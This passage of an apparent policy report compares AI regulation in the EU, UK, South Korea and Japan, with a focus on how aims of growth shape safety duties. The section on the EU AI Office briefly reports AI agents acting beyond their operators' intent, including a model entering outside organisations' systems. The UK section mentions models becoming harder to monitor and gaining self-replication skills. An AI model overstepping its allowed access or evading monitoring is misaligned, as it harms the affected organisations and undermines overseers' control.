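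The Commission's version would have tied the start of the duties to the standards. If it had confirmed in January 2027 that the standards were ready, the duties on hiring software would have started six months later, in July. The final text instead sets a fixed start date in December 2027. Denmark and Ireland preferred fixed dates, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), and Ireland said they would give everyone legal certainty. That is a real benefit, but a fixed date also prevents the duties from starting sooner if the standards are ready early.

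Critics saw the bill as deregulation. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, accused the Commission of weakening standards "under the guise" of technical simplification. The European consumer organisation BEUC also objected to the delay.

The 16-month delay also exempts more products, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the requirements. Under the old date, only software launched before August 2026 would have been exempt. This may matter less than it sounds because companies update AI products often, but the exemption gives them a reason to avoid significant changes.

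The missing standards justify some delay, but not an exemption with no end date. The European Union set an end date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030, and it could have done the same for private employers.

### Smaller changes in scope

The Commission also wanted to end a registration duty for providers who conclude that their system isn't high-risk even though it is meant for a sensitive area such as hiring. These providers must list the system in a public EU database. Data protection authorities and civil society groups objected because outsiders would have had no easy way to find doubtful cases. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the duty survived, with fewer details to fill in. US agencies, by comparison, can downgrade a high-impact use by notifying an official in writing.

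The EU removed industrial machinery entirely from the Act's main regime. The Commission must write matching AI requirements into the law on machinery, to apply by August 2028. This reduces protection only if those requirements turn out weaker than the Act's. The EU also clarified that AI used purely for convenience or efficiency isn't a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people.

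### Article 4 and the user-competence hypothesis

Article 4 is the part of the Act that comes closest to addressing how competently people use AI. Since February 2025 it had required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff and others operating AI for them had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The requirement covered ordinary office tools as well as high-risk systems.

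The Commission proposed to drop this duty. Instead, it and the member states would encourage AI literacy. Companies had told it that a single rule didn't suit everyone, and it thought the burden fell hardest on small firms. A Council draft from February 2026 took much the same approach.

Estonia objected that AI literacy "is necessary for competitiveness" and suggested that governments support companies without taking over the companies' duty. The EU's data protection authorities also opposed the change, and a European doctors' organisation wanted to keep the requirement for a sufficient level of literacy. Parliament's wording prevailed almost unchanged. Companies must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

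The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) calls this an obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary model. A company has to make an effort suited to its staff and the people its AI affects, but it doesn't have to achieve a result. Lewis Silkin advises clients to document their training and says they needn't certify anyone's competence.

Suppose an insurer shows its claims staff a one-hour video about its AI tools, and half the staff fail the quiz at the end. The insurer would have struggled to call that a sufficient level of literacy under the old wording. It has a better defence under the new wording, although a regulator could still find the video unsuited to claims staff. The old duty already required only what a company could reasonably do, so the change is smaller than the Commission's original plan but not trivial.

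The Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties but abolish the general duty to train staff, which it identified as its largest single saving. This counts against a simple version of the user-competence hypothesis. If a competitiveness aim reduced safety to training users, we would expect the training duty to survive while the duties on developers shrank.

The literacy change is also better evidence than the delay that competitiveness influenced the simplification. Late standards might have forced a postponement whatever the Commission thought about growth. But companies didn't need those standards to train their staff, and the stated reasons for the literacy change were mostly about cost and flexibility.

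A subtler version of the hypothesis is still plausible. Governments that want more AI use may be happy to promote literacy as long as they don't have to impose it on companies. The US Labor Department's voluntary framework fits that pattern, as did the Commission's proposal. In both cases officials valued trained users but seem to have cared more about keeping the burden on business light.

Article 4's remaining duty matters more during the delay because the separate rule requiring deployers of high-risk systems to use trained overseers doesn't apply until the other high-risk duties do. Until then, the Act's only requirement that employers train the people who run their hiring software is the general duty in Article 4.

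There is some evidence that companies receive support with AI literacy, but little evidence of results. The EU website data.europa.eu describes a repository of literacy practices collected through two surveys. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November national officials compared their experience with AI literacy. Neither activity measures whether trained staff catch more errors.

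### New bans in a simplification bill

The bill also gained a safety measure that the Commission hadn't proposed. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after manipulated sexual images, some possibly of children, appeared there. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the investigation concerned X's AI tool Grok and used an EU law other than the AI Act. Spain then proposed adding a ban to the AI Act, and Belgium and Ireland supported the idea. Finland didn't want to add bans to the omnibus because they might delay the whole bill until close to the August deadline.

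The final text bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations:

- Producing such material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical changes, and the provider hasn't put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place.

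Deployers break it only if they use a system in order to make such material.

The second situation matters most for general image generators. The developer has to take technical measures, such as removing harmful training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output, and it must respond when people find ways around them. It can't just forbid abuse in its terms of use and hold the customer responsible.

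A bill meant to make Europe more competitive covered more harms than the law it amended, probably because of the public scandal over such images. The scandal also involved victims whom AI training could not have protected. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, too recently for any record of enforcement.

### A stronger AI Office

The AI Office, part of the Commission, already supervised general-purpose models. The omnibus extends its exclusive authority to many systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from another company in its group, and to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office supervises a model developer's own chatbot, but a national authority normally supervises one that a retailer builds on another company's model.

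For these systems, the AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, demand access to a system and make a company's promises binding. It can fine companies and impose daily penalties on those that won't cooperate. It must also publish its decisions on violations and name the company. The American CAISI has none of these powers and tests models only by agreement.

The European Parliament wanted to add a competitiveness clause that would have required the AI Office to promote innovation, competitiveness and fundamental rights while enforcing the Act. Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* describes the amendment. The final text leaves out this explicit dual mandate, which would have carried the risks that Biber and Carrigan describe.

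The AI Office supervises companies and may also set up a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised setting for developing and testing new AI, with priority for smaller firms. If it favours one of these jobs over the other, the cause will more likely be staffing than a missing clause. The Commission estimated that the new tasks would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff. A report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The omnibus requires "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process.

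### The AI Office since August 2026

The delay didn't affect the rules for general-purpose models. Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that these rules had applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and order companies to reduce risks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

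The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers and dealt with safety and copyright.

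On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the EU could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also said that the Act "is fully enforced". That could be true only of the parts that already apply, since the main high-risk duties are at least a year away.

By October the AI Office had asked OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that had entered three outside organisations' systems. Both companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. The Act's product-safety design may contribute to this uncertainty, because its duties mainly concern models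 that a company puts on the EU market, and these incidents happened during the companies' own testing.

The Commission sent both companies further questions in November. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Asking questions is a sensible start, but so far the AI Office seems to have imposed no fines and ordered no changes to a model. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three research and advocacy groups, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, urged EU leaders to go further, with fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for more capacity to verify it. They are right that a questionnaire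 can't verify those declarations on its own. The AI Office has the legal power to test a model directly, but it remains to be seen whether it will get the staff to do so.

### Answers for the AI Act

Article 4 applies to nearly every provider and deployer, and the bans also apply generally. The Act's main duties differ between high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

| Question | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
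|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Providers and deployers | Model developers |
| Which harms count? | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, including discrimination | Systemic risks from the most capable models. Copyright rules apply more widely. |
| Does the duty bind? | Yes, but only from December 2027 or August 2028, and many older systems are exempt. | Yes, since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
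| What shows that someone carried it out? | Little yet. The Commission is consulting on a template for deployers' rights assessments until January 2027. | Requests to more than 30 providers and repeated questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but no known fine |

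## The UK institute and the regulators' growth duty

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute can only ask developers for access to their models, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand access and fine them. The aim of economic growth has entered British AI safety work through the institute, which the government renamed in 2025, citing growth, and through a law that requires many regulators to consider growth. The renaming changed no law, but it got far more attention than the regulators' duty.

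### From safety to security

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute's founding paper, the technology department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (DSIT, 2023), set four priorities for testing advanced AI: misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, announced the new name. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

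| Subject | Remit of November 2023 | Remit of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Part of the priority on misuse | The main focus |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not singled out | A new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of the priority on society | Excluded |
| Speech | Disinformation and effects on democracy | Freedom of speech excluded |
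| Persuasion and psychological harm | Listed | Not mentioned |
| Loss of human control | One of the four priorities | Missing from the press release, but in Kyle's letter to an MP ten days later |
| Growth | Safer AI would lead to wider adoption | Public confidence would lead to wider adoption and growth |

The last row weakens the idea that bias was dropped because of a growth aim. Sunak's government also expected the institute to "pave the way for increased adoption of advanced AI", but it still put bias on the list.

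In his letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department would deal with bias in other ways. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new methods of reducing discrimination, and work on AI assurance (checking that systems are safe and reliable). Neither is a full substitute for the institute, which can test leading models before their public release.

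### What the institute did next

The AI Security Institute did more work on how models themselves behave after it was renamed. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The institute puts the project's grant funding at more than £15 million. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 covered tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. Success rates on these tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

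In a letter of 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI companies using AI to build their next models. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the passage Burnham read to MPs, in which the institute said AI could advance faster than people's ability "to oversee and control" it. The institute stressed that it was highly uncertain about this. It also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The letter suggests that the institute's concerns extend beyond criminals and hostile states.

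The institute's security work also grew. In May 2026 it reported that the length of cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. It also found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Unlike CAISI, the institute still publicises results for leading American models. Two OpenAI tools broke its hardest hacking test in five hours, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

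The institute also published some research on social harm after it was renamed. In December 2025 the journal Science published its large study of political persuasion by chatbots. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, but also less accurate. The same month, the institute reported that nearly 10% of people in the UK used chatbots for emotional purposes every week. Both subjects fall under "societal impacts" in the 2023 remit. Some of this work may have started before the renaming, so it doesn't prove that the institute would take on such projects now.

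The AI Safety Institute had two dozen researchers a few months after its launch. By October 2026 it had more than a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech the AI minister gave at Imperial College. The Associated Press's comparison with CAISI implies an annual budget of roughly $80 million, before HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. The institute also moved closer to the prime minister in July 2026, when Burnham abolished the technology department and put the institute in the Cabinet Office.

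*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament, listed the institute with OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations whose AI agents had done things their operators didn't intend. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. It stopped the relevant tests, published an investigation and tightened its controls.

### Label or loss?

Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the staff had "always focused on", and promised that the work wouldn't change. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, agreed that it had focused on security from the start. The record since then mostly supports them. The institute gives more attention than before to loss of control, the subject one would most expect it to neglect under a security label.

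But the institute's scope did change. In the UK government's 2023 announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. Explicitly excluding bias narrows the harms the institute covers, even if its staff had done little work on bias. It also makes it harder for the institute to start such work if, say, a new model turns out to rank women's job applications lower.

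In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group, objects instead to the partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. It sees the partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, where it thinks such systems carry serious risks. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), AI Now staff members Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have replaced the strict safety methods of older engineering fields with vaguer ones that favour military adoption. Their evidence concerns the United States. In Britain, Kyle said the laboratory would help assess what advanced AI can do, which is different from certifying it for military use.

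The growth aim may have had more influence on the government's relations with AI companies. The press release that renamed the institute also announced a deal with Anthropic to help grow the economy. In October 2026 the Treasury said that OpenAI and Anthropic would give a new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models. The government depends on favours from companies whose models it tests. This resembles the conflict Carrigan found in agencies that both support and restrain the same target, though here different parts of government do the two jobs.

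### What the growth duty requires

Most British rules on AI come from regulators that predate chatbots. Lloyd (2025), the government's spokesperson in the House of Lords, said in *AI Security Institute* in October 2025 that existing regulators should handle most AI systems "at the point of use", under laws such as data protection and equality law. These regulators therefore deal with much of the work on bias that the institute gave up.

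Many UK regulators have the growth duty from section 108 of the Deregulation Act. Ministers decide by order which regulators it covers. The first list took effect in 2017 and includes the Health and Safety Executive, the Care Quality Commission, the medicines regulator and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Ministers added the communications, energy and water regulators in 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority has a separate growth objective under another Act.

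A regulator that must "have regard" to growth has to consider it properly, but doesn't have to achieve it or rank it first. Suppose a regulator plans to require an independent bias test for software that screens job applications. It must consider what the test would cost small firms and whether a cheaper measure would work, but it can still require the test if it has good reasons. A company could ask a court to review the decision if the regulator had ignored growth, but would probably lose if the regulator had weighed growth and put fairness first. The government's guidance says the duty isn't meant to pursue growth at the expense of necessary protections.

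### What ministers asked for

In its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, Sunak's government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI. The first is "safety, security and robustness", and the others are transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. The principles had no legal force. The government expected to require regulators to have due regard to them later, but it put that off, and Labour doesn't seem to have revived the idea.

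A listed regulator dealing with AI has a legal duty to consider growth but no matching duty to consider the AI principles. Older laws partly fill this gap by requiring many regulators to protect health, privacy or equal treatment. The gap matters most for new risks that no older law covers.

The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the Labour government, went further on growth. Its 50 recommendations included more funding for regulators' AI skills, more regulatory sandboxes, and making safe AI innovation part of departments' strategic guidance to regulators. It also called for every regulator to report publicly each year on how it had enabled growth and innovation through AI. If these measures proved too slow, the plan recommended that the government consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance", which could license trials that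 override a sector's usual rules.

Clifford also recommended continued support for the institute, so the plan wasn't hostile to safety. But an annual report on growth with no matching report on harm prevented is the kind of uneven measurement that Holmstrom and Milgrom warned about. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, which supports the sector-based approach, says many regulators lack the money, powers and expertise to deal with bias, privacy and misinformation. Such regulators will find it easier to report a new sandbox than to investigate an algorithm.

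### The Information Commissioner's answer

The ICO is an example of how a regulator handled the two aims. It enforces data protection law, which applies to many biased decisions because they use personal data. In December 2024 ministers asked regulators for ideas to help the economy grow, and in March 2025 the ICO announced a set of commitments in response.

The ICO proposed a single set of rules for companies that develop or use AI, which it wanted ministers to turn into a statutory code. This could serve both growth and public protection. A firm that sells hiring software would know what the regulator expects, and a rejected applicant would have a clearer standard to point to. The ICO also proposed to temporarily exempt companies from specific legal requirements so they could test new ideas under strict controls. This favours growth more clearly, though a small supervised trial can also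 reveal a fault before it affects thousands of people.

In June 2025 the ICO published its AI and biometrics strategy, *Preventing harm, promoting trust*. The ICO planned to scrutinise automated decisions in recruitment, police use of facial recognition, and the developers of foundation models. It treated safety as more than training users, and it kept bias on its agenda after Kyle removed it from the institute's.

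The growth duty had applied to the ICO for nearly eight years by then, so the duty alone probably didn't produce the 2025 commitments. The request from ministers is a better explanation. Regulators had reason to take it seriously because in January 2025 ministers replaced the chair of the competition regulator with someone they thought would do more for growth.

### The missing AI bill

Labour came to power in 2024 promising binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI. A ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament repeated the promise the following winter and said the law would strengthen the institute's role. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, still described legislation as a clear ambition in March 2025. Four months later, an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. Clark's reply, *AI Security Institute* (2025), cited the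 Action Plan and regulation at the point of use, and didn't mention a bill.

The institute still has no power to make a company share a model. This became a problem in September 2026, when the White House asked AI companies to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute regained access after 17 days.

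In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It identifies ten gaps in British AI safety rules, including the lack of compulsory incident reports, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and a power to stop a release. The MPs see growth as a reason to legislate, because they want AI to spread through the economy and argue that it won't unless people trust it.

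Ministers have sent mixed signals. In October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Later that month, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government had proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill granting broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere and test their products. On 30 November, Burnham set out four principles, including rapid incident reports and independent verification. Six days later, his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law on frontier AI and said testing before release shouldn't become a legal duty.

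Reynolds's reason was that Britain might lose access to the best models. He also told the BBC that no single country could pass such a law. Constantin adds that officials fear a new regulator could make the institute lose its early access to American tools. This is a safety argument as well as an economic one, because the institute needs access to the tools to test them.

September's interruption partly supports Reynolds, because it showed how much Britain depends on American goodwill. But Britain had passed no such law when it lost access, so holding off on legislation doesn't guarantee access. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, says Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU already does this, though its market is much larger. Reynolds's argument is also weaker against rules on incident reports or whistleblowers, which wouldn't require companies to hand over an unreleased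 model.

### Answers for the institute and the growth duty

| Question | The institute | The growth duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The institute. Developers share models voluntarily. | The regulators on the ministers' list |
| Which harms count? | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime and loss of control. Ministers have excluded bias. | It adds none. Each regulator's own laws define the harms. |
| Does the duty bind? | It puts no duty on developers, and the institute can't compel access. | Yes, but only to consider growth. A regulator may still put safety first. |
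| What shows that someone carried it out? | Published evaluations, research grants, and more staff and money | The ICO's 2025 commitments, though pressure from ministers explains them better than the duty does |

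## The promotion laws of South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan each enacted an AI law in 2025. Both laws devote more space to promoting the AI industry than to restraining it. Their safety provisions differ in force. The Korean law imposes duties on companies, backed by small fines that the government has suspended, while the Japanese law calls for companies to cooperate with the government and contains no fines.

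### What the Korean Act requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its purpose is to protect human rights and dignity and improve the quality of life "while strengthening national competitiveness", as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The government's plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), sets the more specific goal of making the country one of the world's top three AI powers.

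According to Lee (2026), in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, lawmakers boast that 80–90% of the Act promotes industry. That looks exaggerated, since the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026) lists 17 articles on developing AI and its industry and ten on ethics and trustworthiness. But several of the ten impose no duty on companies, such as one on voluntary ethics committees. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025) places the Act between a European model based on rights and an American one based on industry, somewhat closer to the American.

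The safety provisions contain three main sets of duties:

- **Labelling.** Businesses must tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, and must label what generative AI produces. The Korean news site Digital Today explains that a logo is enough inside an app. Content that people download or share needs either a label they can see or hear, or a notice combined with a machine-readable mark. Realistic deepfake videos need a visible one.
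- **High-impact AI.** The Act lists ten areas, including drinking water, medical devices, loans, hiring, student assessment and biometric analysis in criminal investigations. Operators must have a plan to protect users, provide human oversight and document their safety measures. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that they must also "make efforts" to assess effects on fundamental rights, which is weaker than having to assess them.
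- **Very large models.** Developers must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, manage incidents and report to the government.

To decide whether a system in a listed area is high-impact, the Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, considers how severe and frequent the risks to fundamental rights are. When the law took effect, the government said the law covered vehicles at Level 4 or above, which drive themselves. A maker of software that scores job applicants would have been less sure whether its product was high-impact.

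### From a safety duty to a compute threshold

The Act's safety duty applies to very large models. In the enforcement decree, the detailed rules that accompany the law, the ministry set the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations) over a model's entire training, the same figure as in California's SB 53. Lee describes this figure as a rate per second, which is a common mistake. A data centre performing 10²⁰ useful operations every second would reach the total in about 11.6 days.

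A rule of thumb gives a rough idea of which models cross the line. If N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) that a model uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of pieces, called tokens, in its training data, then

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

The three models below are invented.

| | N | D | Operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.7% |
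| Model B | 200 billion | 30 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 36% |
| Model C | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 120% |

Only Model C crosses the threshold. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies here too, since Model B might be more dangerous than Model C if its developer had used better data or methods.

The duty may not apply even to Model C. Digital Today reports that a system must meet three tests together: the compute total, the use of state-of-the-art technology, and a risk of broad and serious effects on people's fundamental rights. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the same combination in the ministry's draft safety notice. A developer could therefore argue that a two-year-old model no longer uses state-of-the-art technology, although it would be no safer than when it was released.

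It is unclear whether the duty has applied to anyone. The ministry doesn't seem to have named a model that meets all three tests, and outsiders can't tell whether any does because leading developers rarely publish their training compute. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), the Korea Herald's report on the day the law took effect, called South Korea the first country to formally set safety requirements for frontier AI, but that distinction will mean little if no frontier model qualifies.

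### A year without fines

The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry has promised not to impose any fines for at least a year, until 22 January 2027 at the earliest. The law firm Shin & Kim notes that the pause also covers investigations and corrective orders. The ministry will make exceptions only in extreme cases that cause serious social problems, such as deaths or human rights violations.

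The EU postponed its high-risk duties themselves. In Korea the duties apply, and only the consequences of ignoring them are on hold.

The ministry had a respectable reason for the pause, though it had helped create that reason. It had promised a draft decree by the end of June 2025 but did not publish one until 8 September. A compulsory 40-day preview period began on 12 November, so companies had at most about a month with the final rules before they took effect. The industry had also been lobbying for more time, and one lawmaker proposed delaying the Act until January 2029.

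The ministry has offered advice in place of enforcement. It published guidelines and opened a support desk on the day the law took effect. MLex's *South Korea opens help desk as AI law takes effect* (2026) reports that the staff include experts from Korea's AI Safety Institute and that consultations are confidential. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the desk had received 461 online queries by late September, 212 of them about labelling and other transparency duties. These figures show that companies take the law seriously enough to ask about it, and suggest that much of their effort is going into labelling, the duty that is easiest to meet and does the least to make a system safe.

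Some companies may be complying without the threat of a fine. In *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US International Trade Administration tells American firms to assess their compliance before launching in Korea.

The AI Safety Institute also tests models. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) found that it had evaluated 42 by August 2026, but none before release. South Korea has no legal or institutional channel for developers to hand over unreleased models. The ministry replied that public bodies rarely publish evaluations of commercial models and that its institute had done so for Kanana, a model from the Korean company Kakao. That is a fair point about openness, and CAISI's record on American models is worse. But a test after release comes too late to keep a dangerous model off the market, and the ministry didn't say whether it would introduce earlier tests.

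There is no sign that the ministry had opened an investigation under the Act by early December.

### What Parliament changed in 2026

The National Assembly passed amendments to the Act on 30 December 2025, before the Act took effect. Most of the amendments that needed detailed rules took effect on 21 July 2026. The rules, described in Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), help public bodies identify which AI products to prioritize when buying.

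The amendment also protects the "AI-vulnerable", whom it defines as people who have difficulty using AI products. The ministry's draft rules added job seekers, women returning to work, farmers, fishers and employees of small firms outside the capital region, because these groups have less access to expensive, high-performance services. A job seeker therefore counts as vulnerable because she can't afford those services, not because an employer's software might wrongly reject her. The government must give the AI-vulnerable a say in policy.

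More changes are likely. The ministry planned for a task force to start reviewing the Act in February 2026, according to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*. In November the national AI strategy committee decided that the government should amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, and that defence, which the Act excludes, should have a separate law (김, 2026, in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

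### Too much regulation or too little?

Korean industry says the Act is too burdensome. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, 98% of 101 AI startups said they weren't ready to comply. Lee points out that the Act applies to businesses of every size, though small ones have no compliance department. American groups have made similar complaints. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank, objects that the Act's definitions cover ordinary tools and that it makes companies file reports, whereas the government should be checking how their systems perform. The trade association CCIA (2025) asked for more precise definitions.

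The survey is weaker evidence than it looks because it measured readiness before the decree was final, when a startup could hardly have been ready. It is also little evidence of cost. Fines are suspended and capped at $20,000, so the main burden is uncertainty.

Civil society groups say the Act does too little for people harmed by AI. Lee illustrates this with the sexual images that people made with xAI's Grok. Under the Act, xAI would have had to label the images and could have been fined up to 30 million won for not doing so, but a label does little to help the women depicted. Victims have some protection under another Korean law, which sets a prison sentence of up to five years for making such images in order to distribute them. That law targets the person who makes the image, while the EU's new ban also requires the developer to have safeguards.

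Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, criticised the lack of procedures for deciding who is responsible and compensating victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). He also thought it unclear which companies have which duties. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act* makes the same complaint about the text of the Act.

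Both sides are right about the vagueness, and it hurts them in different ways. Suppose two companies sell a chatbot that advises people whether to see a doctor. The careful one pays lawyers to find out whether this is a high-impact health service, then hires someone to supervise it. The careless one decides that it isn't, and nobody is likely to check during the grace period. Korea's human rights commission warned of this kind of gap. A clearer definition would save the careful company money and protect patients better, so promoting industry and improving safety don't conflict in this case.

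### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's AI Promotion Act became law in June 2025. Article 3 sets the objective of enhancing the "international competitiveness" of Japan's AI industries (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025). It also states that improper use of AI could lead to crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, and calls for transparency and other necessary measures.

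Article 7 of Japan's Act contains the only duties on business. Companies that develop, provide or use AI should try to become more efficient and create new industries through its "active utilization". They must also cooperate with national and local government measures under the Act. Japan therefore makes growth part of the conduct it expects of companies, while most governments keep it as an aim for themselves. Article 8 asks citizens to deepen their understanding of AI and to cooperate.

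Under Article 16 of Japan's Act, the government must collect information, analyse cases where AI misuse has infringed people's rights, and give guidance or advice based on what it finds. The Act doesn't let officials enter a company's premises or force it to hand over documents, and it sets no penalty for refusing to cooperate. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* says the government may also disclose information publicly, so ignoring advice could damage a company's reputation.

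The two laws differ in what officials could do if the hiring software ranked women lower than equally qualified men. Once the grace period ended, the Korean ministry could investigate whether the operator had met its duties for high-impact AI and order it to correct any failures. The Japanese government could study the case and advise the company to fix the software. If the company declined, officials would have to use another law, such as one on employment or privacy.

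Government advice may influence companies more in Japan than elsewhere, because officials there have long steered companies through informal guidance. A large Japanese firm that depends on good relations with ministries will probably follow the advice, but a foreign developer with no office in Tokyo has less reason to.

Japan's competitiveness aim is linked unusually directly to its law's lack of penalties. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* says that Japan responded to low AI adoption and investment by deliberately avoiding strict rules and penalties that might stifle development.

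### What Japan's plans made of safety

The Act requires a Basic Plan, and the cabinet adopted the first in December 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". It lists many risks, including false outputs, discrimination, privacy, environmental damage, disinformation and cyberattacks. The government wanted to deal with these risks partly to "dispel public anxiety" so that more people would try AI, which made safety a means to adoption, as in the American order of 2019.

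The plan's most concrete safety measure was to immediately double the staff of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The government's benchmark was the British institute, which had about 200 people and an initial budget of about £100 million. For companies, the government relied on voluntary action and on guidelines it had issued four days before the plan.

The second plan came only seven months later, because AI agents had changed the government's view of the risks. The institute's tasks under *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) include evaluating frontier models to deter threats to national security, sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities, and writing guidelines for agents. The government also promised more public advice services for people harmed by AI and said it would keep the AI Act under review.

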